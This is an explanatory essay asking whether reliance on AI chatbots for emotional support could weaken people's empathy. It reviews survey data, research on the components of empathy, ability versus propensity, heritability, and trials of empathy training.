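# Could reliance on AI for emotional support weaken people's own empathy?

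## The worry and how people use AI for emotional support

A student who used to call a friend after a bad day now talks to a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It replies immediately, at length and kindly. The student feels better, but the friend never hears about the bad day. Some psychologists and philosophers think that if millions of people form habits like this, they could become worse at understanding and comforting one another.

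The worry is about empathic capacity, which is how well a person can understand, share and respond to another's feelings when they try. The term covers several abilities that don't necessarily change together. Capacity differs from propensity, which is how readily a person uses those abilities without being asked, so someone can be good at comforting people but rarely do it.

### The argument

Laid out in steps, the worry has four premises:

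- P1: Empathic capacity depends on practice.
- P2: It declines without practice.
- P3: Reliance on AI for emotional support reduces practice.
- P4: Nothing makes up for the loss.

Conclusion: reliance on AI for emotional support weakens people's empathic capacity.

All four premises have to hold, which makes the argument more fragile than it sounds. If each were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four hold would be about 41%.

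Each premise also needs its own kind of evidence. To test P1, researchers can randomly assign some people to practise empathic conversation with feedback and others to no practice, then score both groups. A positive result would not establish P2, because people can keep a skill they learned through practice even after they stop practising, as they do with riding a bicycle. Testing P2 requires scoring the same people again months after they stop.

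P3 is about displacement, which happens when a conversation with AI replaces one between people. Hours spent with a chatbot are poor evidence of this. If the student talks to a chatbot at two in the morning while the friend is asleep, and would otherwise have lain awake, the chatbot hasn't replaced a conversation with the friend. Better evidence would be the number of conversations people have with each other, ideally measured in an experiment that randomly assigns AI use.

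P4 is the hardest to check, because almost anything might compensate. The student might rehearse an apology with the chatbot and then go and make it, or might have more patience for friends after complaining to the chatbot. The best check is to measure the net result with an unassisted test, which measures what people can do without AI help. It would be given over time to AI users and to similar people who use AI less.

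In the phone call, the student asked for comfort and the friend gave it, so when a chatbot replaces the call, the friend loses a chance to give comfort. The student loses practice at opening up and at noticing how the friend reacts, and perhaps also the return call when the friend has a bad day. A study that tested only chatbot users could miss part of the loss, since the friend may never have used a chatbot.

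Some people rely on AI by confiding in it instead of a person, and some by having it write their supportive messages. For example, a man whose colleague has lost her father might ask a chatbot for a condolence note and send it. The two people still communicate, but he has skipped imagining how she feels and finding words for it. Professionals can also use AI for empathic replies, as when a doctor sends a frightened patient an answer that software drafted. The doctor may face such messages every day and so could miss many chances to practice empathy, and an employer may be the one who decides to use AI.

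All of this is emotional offloading, which means handing an AI system emotional work that a person would otherwise do alone or with other people. It might cause two kinds of harm. The first is atrophy, which is losing an ability by not using it. A fifty-year-old doctor is at risk of this. The second is failure to develop, which is never gaining the ability because the practice that builds it did not take place. This is the risk for a thirteen-year-old who has always taken quarrels to a chatbot. Researchers can detect atrophy by testing the same person twice. They can't detect failure to develop this way, because the early score was never high, so they have to compare the person with people who grew up differently.

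### Who has raised it

More than a decade before ChatGPT, the philosopher Shannon Vallor asked what human carers might lose by using "carebots", robots that assist or replace them (*Carebots and Caregivers*, 2011). Other ethicists had mostly focused on how the robots would affect the people receiving care. Vallor later called the wider danger "moral deskilling". Sociologists already used "deskilling" to describe how automation made the hard-won knowledge of machinists and artisans less valuable. In her account, people acquire moral skills much as they learn a craft, by repeating the right actions under the right conditions, so they may lose those skills if technology removes the opportunities to practise. She did not think this was inevitable, because the same technologies might also build moral skills, and carebots might help some carers do their work better.

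Sherry Turkle, a clinical psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has studied people's relations with computers since the 1980s, is more certain. In *How AI Chatbots Are 'Deskilling' Human Empathy*, Cole (2026) uses the word "deskilling" to describe their interview and quotes Turkle's new book: "when we talk to chatbots, we lose the skills required to interact with humans". According to the publisher's description of Turkle's *Artificial Intimacy*, this atrophy happens because relationships with machines give no practice in getting along with people.

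Turkle makes a second claim that is easily confused with the first. "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver," she says in an interview with Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*. Someone who does this may be as able as ever to listen to a friend but find it less worth the trouble. That would be a fall in propensity, which a test of ability would not detect. Turkle is known for talking to people in the settings where they use the technology, which is a good way to find out what might be happening to them. Cole sums up her view as a population giving up its empathy skills "at an alarming rate", but establishing a rate requires at least two measurements, which interviews of this sort do not supply.

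The phrase "emotional offloading" comes from Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* compares his concern to a familiar one about schoolwork: students who have AI write their essays may never learn to think an essay through. If a chatbot soothes him every time he has a problem, Ong says, he doesn't "develop the skills" he needs to handle it himself. He is describing a failure to learn to manage one's own distress. The essay analogy does not show that a person who is poor at this also becomes poor at comforting others.

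In *Empathy and the Human-Moment Gaps of AI Chatbots* (2025), the management scholar Victor Frimpong develops the worry into "empathy displacement theory", which describes change at three levels. Individuals go to a chatbot for comfort instead of a friend or counsellor. Regular users then come to expect instant, polished replies, and human sympathy begins to seem clumsy. Organisations, seeing that customers or patients seem content, spend less on training staff in empathic communication or cut the jobs that involve it. With fewer people available, individuals turn to the chatbot even more.

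Frimpong presents this as theory without data and lists ways to test it, such as tracking whether people seek human help less often after repeated chatbot use. Most of the theory concerns where people get empathy (P3) rather than whether they lose the ability to give it. The exception is the training cuts, which would take practice away from professionals who never chose to use AI.

Two of the theory's predictions also conflict. It predicts that people will leave human support when a chatbot seems more empathic, and also that more of them will leave when the chatbot falls further short of their expectations. Perhaps both can be true of different people, but anyone testing the theory would have to specify which people each prediction covers. One of the shortcomings the theory builds on, that chatbots forget users between sessions, has also been partly fixed. As Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026)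 point out in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, AI systems now keep personal details from one conversation to the next.

The philosophers Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne, in *LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness*, argue that treating large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as friends risks "social and moral deskilling". Rachel Wood, a cyberpsychology researcher, told reporters that patience, empathy, listening and compromise will atrophy when people substitute AI for real conversation, according to The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026). Shi and colleagues write more cautiously that people who turn to AI more often "may" have fewer chances to develop and practise the skills that close relationships need, which better fits the evidence so far.

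### How many people do this

In the best recent survey on this question, 10% of American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support, and a smaller share used them for companionship. The figures come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026.

Younger adults are much more likely to get emotional support from AI. According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, the share is 20% among adults under 30, 13% from 30 to 49, 4% from 50 to 64 and 2% at 65 and over. But in a separate survey in June 2026, Pew found that 49% of adults under 30 think chatbots hurt the people who use them as support for loneliness.

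Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 16% had used one for casual conversation. The survey dates from autumn 2025, so these shares may well have grown.

Other surveys produce higher numbers, mostly because they count something broader or leave out people who don't use AI. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a Rithm Project survey that asked teenagers about "personal and relational" support. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) includes social exchanges as well as emotional ones. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) covers only people who already use generative AI, and counts coping advice and other mental health help. *Massive New Study Shows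 How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey that asked more than 16,000 young people about companionship.

| Source | Who | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | All US adults | Emotional support | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | US teenagers, 13–17 | Emotional support or advice, ever | 12% |
| Hopelab, citing the Rithm Project | US teenagers | Personal and relational support | 18% |
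| Shi and colleagues, citing a US survey | AI users | Emotional support, ever | about 25% |
| Elon University | US adults who use the internet | Significant emotional or social interactions | 27% |
| Gawel | Adults who use generative AI | Emotional support, coping advice, other mental health help | nearly a third |
| Gault, on Gallup's survey | Ages 15–22, 16 countries | AI as a companion | 33% |

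About half of the adults in Pew's survey don't use chatbots, so one in ten adults is about one in five chatbot users, which is close to the 25% that Shi and colleagues cite. I am more wary of the claim in the publisher's description of Turkle's book that over 70% of teenagers "rely on AI for companionship and emotional support". That is about six times Pew's figure for teenagers, even though Pew asked only whether they had ever done it.

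The companies' own records give a much lower figure. Shi and colleagues cite reports on ChatGPT and Claude that put emotional support at roughly 3% of all interactions. A survey counts anyone who has used AI for support even once, whereas the companies count conversations, most of which are about work, homework or recipes. If a quarter of users account for that 3%, and they chat about as much as everyone else, then roughly one in eight of their conversations is emotional. The true share could be higher, because people often seek support in the middle of other tasks. If someone asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague, the conversation may be recorded as email writing.

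None of these figures measures how much AI support replaces human support. Gallup's researchers say their data cannot show whether AI companionship supplements human relationships or substitutes for them, and Gault notes that about 93% of the young people surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship. A YouGov poll comes a little closer, finding that 13% of US adults had told a chatbot a secret or problem they had told no human, according to The Next Web. But some of those secrets would otherwise have gone untold, and in those cases the chatbot did not replace a conversation with a friend.

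In a South Korean poll of 1,110 young jobseekers, 31% said they turn first to friends when they have a worry and 26% said AI, compared with 18% for family and 13% for romantic partners (Kim, 2026, *사람보다 네가 더 좋아…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*). Jobseekers are not representative of young people in general, and respondents were not asked whom they would have turned to before chatbots existed.

### Why people turn to AI

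People use AI for emotional support in large part because it is convenient. A chatbot is available at 2 a.m. and, as Ong told the Association for Psychological Science, will "sit with me for as long as I need". People who confide in a friend risk embarrassment, judgement or being a burden, and Shi and colleagues think many find AI safer to talk to. They also doubt that most users set out to find a confidant. People come for help with a task, mention how they feel, get a warm answer and come back, and over time their stated preferences can shift toward AI.

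*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 participants read short accounts of happy or painful experiences, each with one reply from a human and one from ChatGPT. Participants rated the ChatGPT replies as more compassionate and preferred them. In two of the experiments the human replies came from the five best of ten writers, and in the other two from volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. But the participants were onlookers rather than the people in distress, and they judged single written replies rather than conversations. The experiments therefore didn't test some of a crisis volunteer's skills, such as hearing a caller's voice change and asking the right question.

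Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, offers a simple explanation, according to the Association for Psychological Science. A language model learns from an enormous number of people consoling one another, so its reply is something like an average of theirs, with individual clumsiness removed. A crowd's average guess at a cow's weight is more accurate than most individual guesses for the same reason.

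The advantage shrinks when people know that an AI wrote the replies. Ong and his colleagues call this the "AI penalty", and researchers disagree about its size. In an earlier experiment that Ovsyannikova and colleagues summarise, AI replies generally made people feel more heard than human replies did, but ratings dropped when people believed a machine had written them. When both sources were correctly labelled, human and AI replies were rated equally. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' own experiments, AI replies stayed ahead even when correctly labelled. Anat Perry of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, by contrast, has found that many people prefer a human reply to an identical AI one once they know the source. One explanation is that sympathy means more when the person offering it gives something up, as a friend does by spending an hour listening.

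The ratings help explain why someone might choose a chatbot over a friend, but they are not evidence that anyone's own empathy has declined. The penalty should discourage confiding in AI, since the student knows that an AI is answering. It is less likely to discourage someone from having AI write the condolence note, because the grieving colleague may never find out.

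## What empathic capacity means and which parts could weaken

Suppose the man who sent his colleague a chatbot's condolence note relies on chatbots this way for years, and a friend then says he has lost his empathy. The friend could mean that he no longer imagines how other people feel, no longer feels any of their sadness, or can't find the words to comfort them. Some of these abilities are probably easier to lose than others.

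### The parts of empathy

Mark Davis, an emeritus professor of psychology at Eckerd College, told the Association for Psychological Science that everybody comes up with a definition of empathy "but nobody agrees". He, Konrath, Breithaupt and other colleagues propose a common vocabulary in a paper due to appear in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*. They keep "empathy" as an umbrella word and want researchers to use narrower terms when they make a claim. Three of these terms matter most here:

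- Perspective taking is forming a picture of what another person thinks or feels.
- Vicarious affect is feeling something similar to what another person feels, because one has seen them feel it.
- Compassion, or sympathy, is concern for another person's well-being and a wish to relieve their suffering.

Perspective taking can go wrong, and empathic accuracy is how closely a person's picture of someone else's experience matches what that other person reports. *What is Sympathy?* points out that people can imagine either what someone else is experiencing or what they themselves would experience in that person's place. If the man adored his father and his colleague feared hers, imagining himself in her place would lead him to picture grief when she mostly feels relief.

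Expressed empathy is what a person says or does that shows understanding and concern, as scored by an observer or the recipient. It is the only part the colleague can see directly.

In *Empathy* (2014), Zaki reviews evidence that vicarious affect and perspective taking rely on different brain systems, and that a person can be strong in one and weak in the other. The two sometimes compete. For example, to understand a friend who is cheerful because she hasn't heard the bad news yet, a person has to reason about a mood they don't share.

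In psychology, the "jingle" fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. "Cognitive empathy", for example, can mean a score on a test of reading other people's feelings or people's own ratings of how well they read them. *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (2019) pooled studies that had measured both and found a negligible relation between them. So if heavy chatbot users rated their own empathy lower than other people rated theirs, that would be very weak evidence that they had become worse at reading a friend's face.

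The reverse mistake, the "jangle" fallacy, is to treat one thing as two because it has two names. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) divide empathy into cognitive, emotional and "motivational" parts. They define the motivational part as an interest in upholding or improving another person's well-being, which is very close to what Davis and his colleagues call compassion. Anyone collecting research on compassion could easily miss these results because they appear under a different name.

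Those results also show why the parts need separate names, since a single empathy score would have hidden the differences between them. In the first of the two experiments, 641 people rated relationship advice on five-point scales without reliably knowing who had written it. They rated the AI's advice higher than human advice for recognizing the other person's feelings (4.08 against 3.56) and for motivation to engage with that person (4.23 against 3.92). But they saw no reliable difference in how much the writer seemed to share the feelings.

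### Ability and propensity

The neuroscientists Keysers and Gazzola argue in *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy* that researchers should study the ability to empathize separately from the propensity to do so, and that propensity may better predict whether people make sacrifices to help others. If they are right, a fall in propensity could do a lot of harm even if everyone's ability stayed the same.

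The idea came from brain scans of people with psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse. Harma Meffert, working with Keysers and Gazzola, studied 18 people with psychopathy and a control group. Participants watched short clips of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. According to TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*, the researchers first asked them to watch the clips as they would a favourite film, and later to imagine what the person in the clip was feeling. Participants also received the touches themselves, so the researchers could see whether watching a touch produced the same pattern of brain activity as receiving one.

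The people with psychopathy showed less of this overlap than the controls when they simply watched, but their responses looked much more like the controls' when they tried to imagine the other person's feelings. The researchers concluded that people with psychopathy can empathise but don't do it spontaneously. The University of Groningen (2013) noted when it announced the study that therapists might therefore do better to get patients to use an ability they already have than to try to build a new one.

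The sample was small, and brain activity is only indirect evidence of what someone feels or understands. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the interpretation "somewhat speculative" for this reason. Behavioural tests give it some support. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, people with strong psychopathic traits do about as well as others on tasks that explicitly ask them to take someone's perspective, and considerably worse on tasks that don't.

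A larger scanning study suggests the opposite. Decety and colleagues showed 121 prison inmates pictures of painful accidents, such as a finger caught in a door, and asked them to imagine the accident happening to themselves or to somebody else (Medical News Today). Inmates who scored high on psychopathy lacked the usual response in brain areas linked to empathy and concern, even when they were trying to imagine another person's pain, according to Neuroscience News' *A Neurological Basis for the Lack of Empathy in Psychopaths*. So it is still unclear how much people with psychopathy can empathize. But researchers could still use Meffert's design to study AI users, by first observing how they respond unprompted and then asking them to try to empathize.

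### Why people avoid empathy

Zaki treats empathy as something people choose, with motives for and against it. They avoid it when it would be painful, when they might have to give something up, or when it would get in the way of competing. They seek it out when it feels good, brings them closer to someone, or makes them look good. Zaki uses these motives to explain why empathy varies. Adam Smith observed that a crowd watching a dancer on a slack rope will writhe and twist along with him, apparently without meaning to. Yet people often feel little for a member of a rival group, and they respond less to someone's suffering when other onlookers are present.

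People act on these motives partly by controlling what they are exposed to. Someone might cross the street to avoid a charity collector, which Zaki calls "situation selection". If it is too late for that, they can look at their phone or tell themselves that the problem isn't so serious.

Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, in *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), argue that people also avoid empathy because it takes mental effort. They ran 11 online studies with a total of 1,204 participants. In the basic version, participants chose between two decks of cards 40 times, and each choice brought up a photograph of a person. With one deck, they had to try to feel what the person was feeling and write a sentence about it. With the other, they described the person's age and gender. Nobody asked them for money or help, and a timer made both tasks take at least ten seconds.

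On average, participants chose the empathy deck only about 36% of the time, though individuals varied widely. Cameron and colleagues then ruled out several simple explanations:

- Writing about feelings may just be harder than writing about age and gender. But when both decks required three words about emotion, and only one required sharing it, participants still chose empathy just 41% of the time.
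- People may want to avoid feeling sad. But they avoided empathising with happy faces too.
- People may dislike dwelling on emotions of any kind. But when one deck asked about their own feelings and the other about someone else's, they preferred their own.

The effect was modest. In hypothetical choices about payment, an extra 39 cents on a two-dollar task was enough, on average, to make empathy as attractive as the alternative.

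People chose empathy much more often when they were more confident in their ability to empathize. In two of the studies, participants did a practice round and then received made-up feedback. Those told they were better than 95% of people at empathy chose it about half the time (48% and 51%), so they no longer avoided it. Those told they were only average chose it 22% and 33% of the time. The feedback also changed how good people thought they were at the other task, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a few sentences of feedback changed how often people chose empathy, and their ability is unlikely to have changed that quickly.

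Other researchers have also found that people avoid empathy. *Motivational effects on empathic choices* replicated the avoidance in seven experiments with 1,348 people and found that choices depended on both the effort and the expected benefits, such as social reward. In *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others*, Bohn describes research that found people also avoid compassion when it feels like work. But looking at photographs of strangers online is very different from listening to a friend. Cameron and colleagues accept that people may seek empathy when it is rewarding, as it can be with family.

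### How an easy alternative could lower propensity

None of these experiments involved AI, but they suggest how it could make people less willing to empathise without reducing their ability to do so. In the card task, people who avoided empathy saved effort and gave up very little. The man with the condolence note benefits even more, because he skips the effort and still gets the rewards that normally make it worthwhile, such as his colleague's thanks and the sense of having been kind. On Zaki's account, this should be very tempting.

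AI might also damage people's confidence. Festor and colleagues summarise an experiment in which people rated their own written advice as less authentic after using ChatGPT to generate some. If reading a chatbot's polished replies makes people feel they are bad at comforting others, the feedback studies suggest they will do it less often. This is a guess, since being worse than a machine may not bother people as much as being worse than their peers.

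People can comfort others less often without a fall in propensity. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* breaks a moment of empathy into steps: a person notices an opportunity, decides whether to take it, and then empathises to some degree. The student's friend never hears about the bad day, so he has no opportunity to notice. He may be as willing as ever to offer comfort if the student called.

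A fall in propensity could still lead to a fall in ability later. Someone who stops choosing to comfort people also stops practising, so if P1 and P2 are true, their skill will eventually decline. The early signs would then be changes in what people do unprompted.

### Three hard cases

A father might ache when his daughter is unhappy but only ever say "that's tough" and offer to fix her car. He has plenty of vicarious affect and compassion, but an observer who scored his words would rate his expressed empathy low, though his daughter might give him more credit for the offer. If he has always been like this, he hasn't lost anything, so "atrophy" is the wrong word. It would fit if he used to write his daughter thoughtful letters, then let a chatbot write them for ten years, and now can't write one alone, though even then only his expressed empathy would have atrophied.

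In a different case, a retired nurse who was wonderful with frightened patients now suggests a chatbot when friends start to tell her their troubles. If a friend insists on talking to her and she is as good as ever, her propensity has fallen and "atrophy" is again the wrong word. If she makes a real effort and no longer knows what to say, it could be atrophy. Her friends may not be able to tell which it is, because they go without comfort either way.

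A sixteen-year-old who has taken every quarrel to a chatbot since he was ten might freeze when a friend starts crying. If chatbot use caused this, it is a failure to develop rather than atrophy, and he needs someone to teach him the skill for the first time. But he may always have been awkward with other people's feelings and liked the chatbot for that reason. The ideal comparison would be with an identical twin who grew up in the same home but rarely used a chatbot.

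### Skill or trait

Researchers use twins to estimate how much of the variation in empathy is genetic. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in some ability than fraternal twins, and both kinds of twins grew up in equally similar conditions, genes probably explain part of the differences between people in that ability. The proportion that genes explain is the ability's heritability.

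An ability can be highly heritable and still decline. Height is highly heritable, yet average height rose in many countries during the twentieth century as people ate better. Similarly, if AI made everyone a little less empathic, the most empathic people might still be the same ones, and heritability might not change. Estimates from twin studies also apply only to the conditions in which the twins grew up, and these twins grew up without today's chatbots.

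Vicarious affect looks the most like a stable trait. A meta-analysis of twin studies, *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy* (2020), estimates that sharing others' emotions is about 48% heritable. Newborns have had almost no practice, yet Zaki notes that they cry when they hear other babies cry. Having less vicarious affect also may not always be a loss. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* describes "empathic distress", in which the response to another person's suffering is so intense that it weakens the boundary between self and other.

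Perspective taking seems to depend more on learning. The same meta-analysis puts the heritability of understanding others' emotions at about 27%. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize* collects twin studies of children's ability to work out what others think, with heritability estimates of 67% at age three, 15% at five and 12% at nine. These estimates are weak evidence that experience matters more as children grow up, because they come from different children in different studies, and the figure for three-year-olds is based on only 119 pairs.

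The closest evidence on empathic accuracy comes from tests of emotion recognition. Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019), in *Shared Environment Effects on Children's Emotion Recognition*, tested 344 seven-year-old twins on faces and voices. Identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins, which suggests that genes explained little of the differences in their scores. The meta-analysis found that family environment explained about 12% of the differences on performance tests, with a plausible range of 3% to 21%. These results fit the idea that children learn to read emotions at home, but they don't show that children learn through practice, because families differ in many other ways.

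Compassion is somewhere in between. In *The developmental origins of a disposition toward empathy* (2008), researchers watched 409 pairs of young twins while their mothers and the examiners pretended to be in pain. Children who showed more concern at one age tended to show more at later ages, and genetic influence grew between 14 and 36 months. But adults will avoid compassion when it takes effort, so a stable disposition doesn't guarantee that people act on it.

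Expressed empathy is the easiest part to think of as a skill, because people can learn to acknowledge a feeling or reflect it back. The Association for Psychological Science observes that chatbots' comforting replies resemble the techniques that counselling courses and listening workshops teach. These twin studies did not measure how well adults comfort someone, so they give no heritability figure for expressed empathy.

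There isn't a good heritability figure for propensity either. Questionnaires come closest, because some of their questions are about what people usually do. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* studied 46,861 people and found that common genetic variants explained about 11% of the differences in their scores. Such studies usually produce lower figures than twin studies because they count only some genetic influences.

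If AI does reduce people's empathic capacity through lack of practice, it is most likely to weaken expressed empathy, perspective taking and empathic accuracy, and least likely to weaken vicarious affect.

| Component | Skill or trait | What a loss would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking | More like a skill | The person has fewer ideas about what a friend might be feeling, or assumes that the friend feels as they would |
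| Empathic accuracy | More like a skill | The person's picture of the friend's feelings matches the friend's own account less well than it used to |
| Vicarious affect | More like a trait | The friend's joy or distress stirs less feeling, even when the person pays close attention |
| Compassion | Mixed | The person knows that the friend is suffering but cares less about relieving it |
| Expressed empathy | Most like a skill | The person understands and cares, but finds it harder to show this without AI help |
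| Propensity (use of all the above) | Depends on effort, reward and confidence | The person comforts the friend as well as ever when asked, but offers less often |

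## How practice and feedback build empathic skill

Researchers have tested P1 mostly on doctors, nurses and therapists, because hospitals and universities run empathy courses and sometimes compare trainees with a control group. These trials leave little doubt that training can improve empathic skill. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from practice, which is what matters for P1.

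### What the trials found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials into one estimate. Trials of empathy training use dozens of different tests, so researchers express the estimate in standard deviations, which measure how spread out people's scores are. An effect of 0.5 means the average trained person scores higher than about 69% of untrained people.

Teding van Berkhout and Malouff (2016), in *The Efficacy of Empathy Training*, pooled 18 randomised trials with 1,018 participants and found an effect size of 0.63. Trials with disappointing results often go unpublished, so they also estimated the results of the missing trials, which lowered the effect size to 0.51. Courses with more hours of training did not have reliably larger effects. This counts slightly against the idea that empathy grows with practice, though 18 very different trials can't show much about the effect of training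 hours.

The largest recent meta-analysis covers only physicians and medical students. In *A systematic review identifying effective teaching methods and their combinations*, Ngo, Sokolovic and colleagues (2025) pooled 109 groups of trainees and found an effect of 0.50. They also detected publication bias and, using a correction method, estimated that 15 studies with larger-than-average effects were missing. This is odd because unpublished failures would leave a gap among the small effects.

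These numbers depend heavily on the control group. In Ngo and colleagues' data, the effect was 0.71 in trials that compared training with no training, but 0.35 when the control group took an unrelated course, such as stress management. The lower figure is probably a better guide to what empathy training itself adds, since people who have just finished any course may try harder on the test.

Digital courses do worse. *The effectiveness of digital interventions for enhancing empathy in adults* (Williams, Xie and colleagues, 2026) pooled 24 trials of apps, online modules, virtual reality and video games. The effect was 0.19, but it fell to 0.07 after correction for publication bias, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of these trials relied on people's ratings of their own empathy, which may partly explain the weak result.

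| Meta-analysis | Trainees | Trials | Usual kind of outcome | Effect | Signs of publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teding van Berkhout and Malouff | Mostly health professionals and students | 18 | Mixed | 0.63 | Yes; 0.51 after correction |
| Ngo and colleagues | Physicians and medical students | 109 samples | Scores from independent raters or ability tests | 0.50 | Yes, in an unusual direction |
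| Williams and colleagues | Adults using digital courses | 24 | Self-report | 0.19 | Yes; 0.07 after correction |

### Whether patients notice

The result of a trial also depends on who does the scoring. Ngo and colleagues found an effect of 0.67 when independent coders or ability tests measured the physician's empathy. The effect was 0.24 when the patient or other person talking to the physician did the rating, and 0.12, which could easily be zero, when physicians rated themselves.

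Serna-Menor, Hervás-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of health professionals who were already treating patients in *Educational and Professional Development Interventions to Strengthen Empathy, Compassion, and Relational Care* (September 2026). The studies were too different to pool, so the reviewers looked at which kinds of result were consistently good. After training, professionals usually rated themselves as more empathic, compassionate or confident, and in several studies observers found that they said more supportive things. Patients and families noticed a difference less often.

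The two reviews address different questions, which may explain why they seem to disagree about self-ratings. Ngo and colleagues used a self-rating only when a trial had no better measure, which left them with ten such trials. Serna-Menor and colleagues counted self-ratings wherever they appeared, including in 12 non-randomised studies that they judged to be at serious risk of bias. Self-ratings are a poor test of P1. People who know they have taken an empathy course may report progress because they expect it, while others may rate themselves no higher than before because the course taught them how much they used to miss.

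The weaker results from patients matter more, because the success of a condolence visit depends on how the bereaved person experiences it. Serna-Menor and colleagues describe one trial in which clinicians learned most of the trust-building behaviours they were taught, yet their patients' overall trust did not clearly improve. In another, clinicians used a wider range of emotional language with simulated patients but did so less consistently in routine interviews. Some training does carry over to real consultations, as in a Cancer Research UK trial where observers found that trained clinicians communicated better in several ways.

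Ngo and colleagues suspect some "teaching to the test". If a course teaches doctors to name the patient's emotion and the coder then counts how often they do so, the score will rise whether or not the patient feels understood. But patients' ratings also reflect factors no course can change, such as whether a patient sees the same doctor twice. The true gain in skill is therefore probably smaller than the gain in coders' scores and larger than the gain in patients' ratings.

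A few trials have also measured patients' pain, anxiety, distress or satisfaction. *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations* draws on a review by Howick and colleagues that found seven such randomised trials. Patients of empathy-trained clinicians did better, but only by 0.18 standard deviations.

### What a course consists of

Most courses combine some of the same five methods, which Ngo and colleagues call didactic teaching, observation, rehearsal, feedback and reflection. In a typical course, an instructor explains what an empathic reply does, and the trainees watch someone give one. They then try it themselves in a role-play, hear what worked and what didn't, and try again. Reflection means thinking or talking about how such conversations have gone.

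Larsson, Werthén and colleagues, in *Does deliberate practice surpass didactic training in learning empathy skills?*, describe the practice stage in unusual detail. Their trainees were Swedish students of psychology, social work, nursing and medicine who had not begun clinical training. Each student watched two short videos of actors playing therapy clients, such as a depressed man or woman who felt unmotivated, and recorded a spoken reply to each. In a group of three or four, the student then went through these steps:

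1. The student played a recorded reply to the group.
2. The instructor commented on it and set the student a personal goal.
3. The student watched the same client again and tried a new reply.
4. The student repeated the new reply two or three times in role-plays with the others.
5. The student wrote the goal down to practise at home.

"Deliberate practice", a term from the psychologist Anders Ericsson's research on expertise, requires a motivated learner, a task slightly beyond their ability, immediate feedback and many repetitions. Just doing something often, like driving to work, doesn't meet these conditions.

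Larsson and colleagues compared two one-hour sessions of this with two hours of lectures, videos and discussion. Raters who didn't know which group a student was in scored the replies out of 50. The students who practised improved significantly and the others didn't. This is limited evidence for P1, because the practice group started about three points behind, at 27.7 against 30.7, and the groups didn't differ significantly at the end. People who score unusually low on one test tend to score closer to average on the next, so some of the improvement may have happened without any practice. The study also had only 36 students, 11 of whom dropped out.

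Larger comparisons don't clearly favour practice either. In Ngo and colleagues' meta-analysis, courses had an effect of 0.49 with rehearsal and 0.55 without it. Feedback made no difference (0.50 with it, 0.52 without). Only didactic teaching seemed to matter. Courses that explained empathy to physicians had an effect of about 0.6, compared with 0.24 for courses that didn't. According to *The effectiveness of empathy training in health care*, the 2016 meta-analysis also found no significant advantage for courses that combined instruction, demonstration, practice and feedback.

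If being told what to say were enough to make doctors more empathic, P1 would be in doubt. Doctors wouldn't need much practice, and a person who rarely comforts anyone could catch up by reading a good book on the subject.

This reading may be wrong. Nobody assigned the ingredients at random across these trials, so courses with rehearsal may have differed from the others in their trainees, tests or control groups. Only 20 of the 109 samples had no rehearsal, and those courses could still include discussion of the trainees' own conversations with patients. A label like "feedback" covers anything from a detailed critique to brief praise. Ngo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which about a third of feedback interventions made performance worse.

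They also ranked combinations of ingredients, using direct and indirect comparisons (if A beats C by more than B does, A probably beats B). Didactic teaching plus rehearsal ranked first, with an effect of 2.08 (plausible range 1.05 to 3.11). An effect of 2.08 would put the average trainee above about 98% of untrained physicians, which is hard to believe. Rehearsal alone ranked barely above no training. The best guess is that practice helps most when people know what they are trying to do, but the evidence for that is weak.

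### Learning from the true answer

In most courses, feedback is an instructor's opinion of a reply. Feedback on empathic accuracy can be stricter, because learners can compare their guesses with something close to a right answer, which is what the other person says they were thinking or feeling.

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed the usual method of measuring how accurately people infer others' thoughts and feelings in the 1980s. Two people have a short conversation on video. Each then watches the recording alone, stops it whenever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Later, an observer watches the same video, stops at the same places and guesses what the person wrote. Raters score how closely the guess matches.

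Researchers can train someone with this method simply by revealing the answer after each guess. *Increasing Empathic Accuracy Through Practice and Feedback in a Clinical Interviewing Course* (Barone, Hutchings and colleagues, 2005) cites an earlier experiment that did this with simulated therapy sessions. Observers' guesses about a person improved as they watched more of that person, even without feedback, and improved faster when they learned the true answers. The improvement without feedback is encouraging for ordinary friendships, in which people get to know someone over years without being told the answers.

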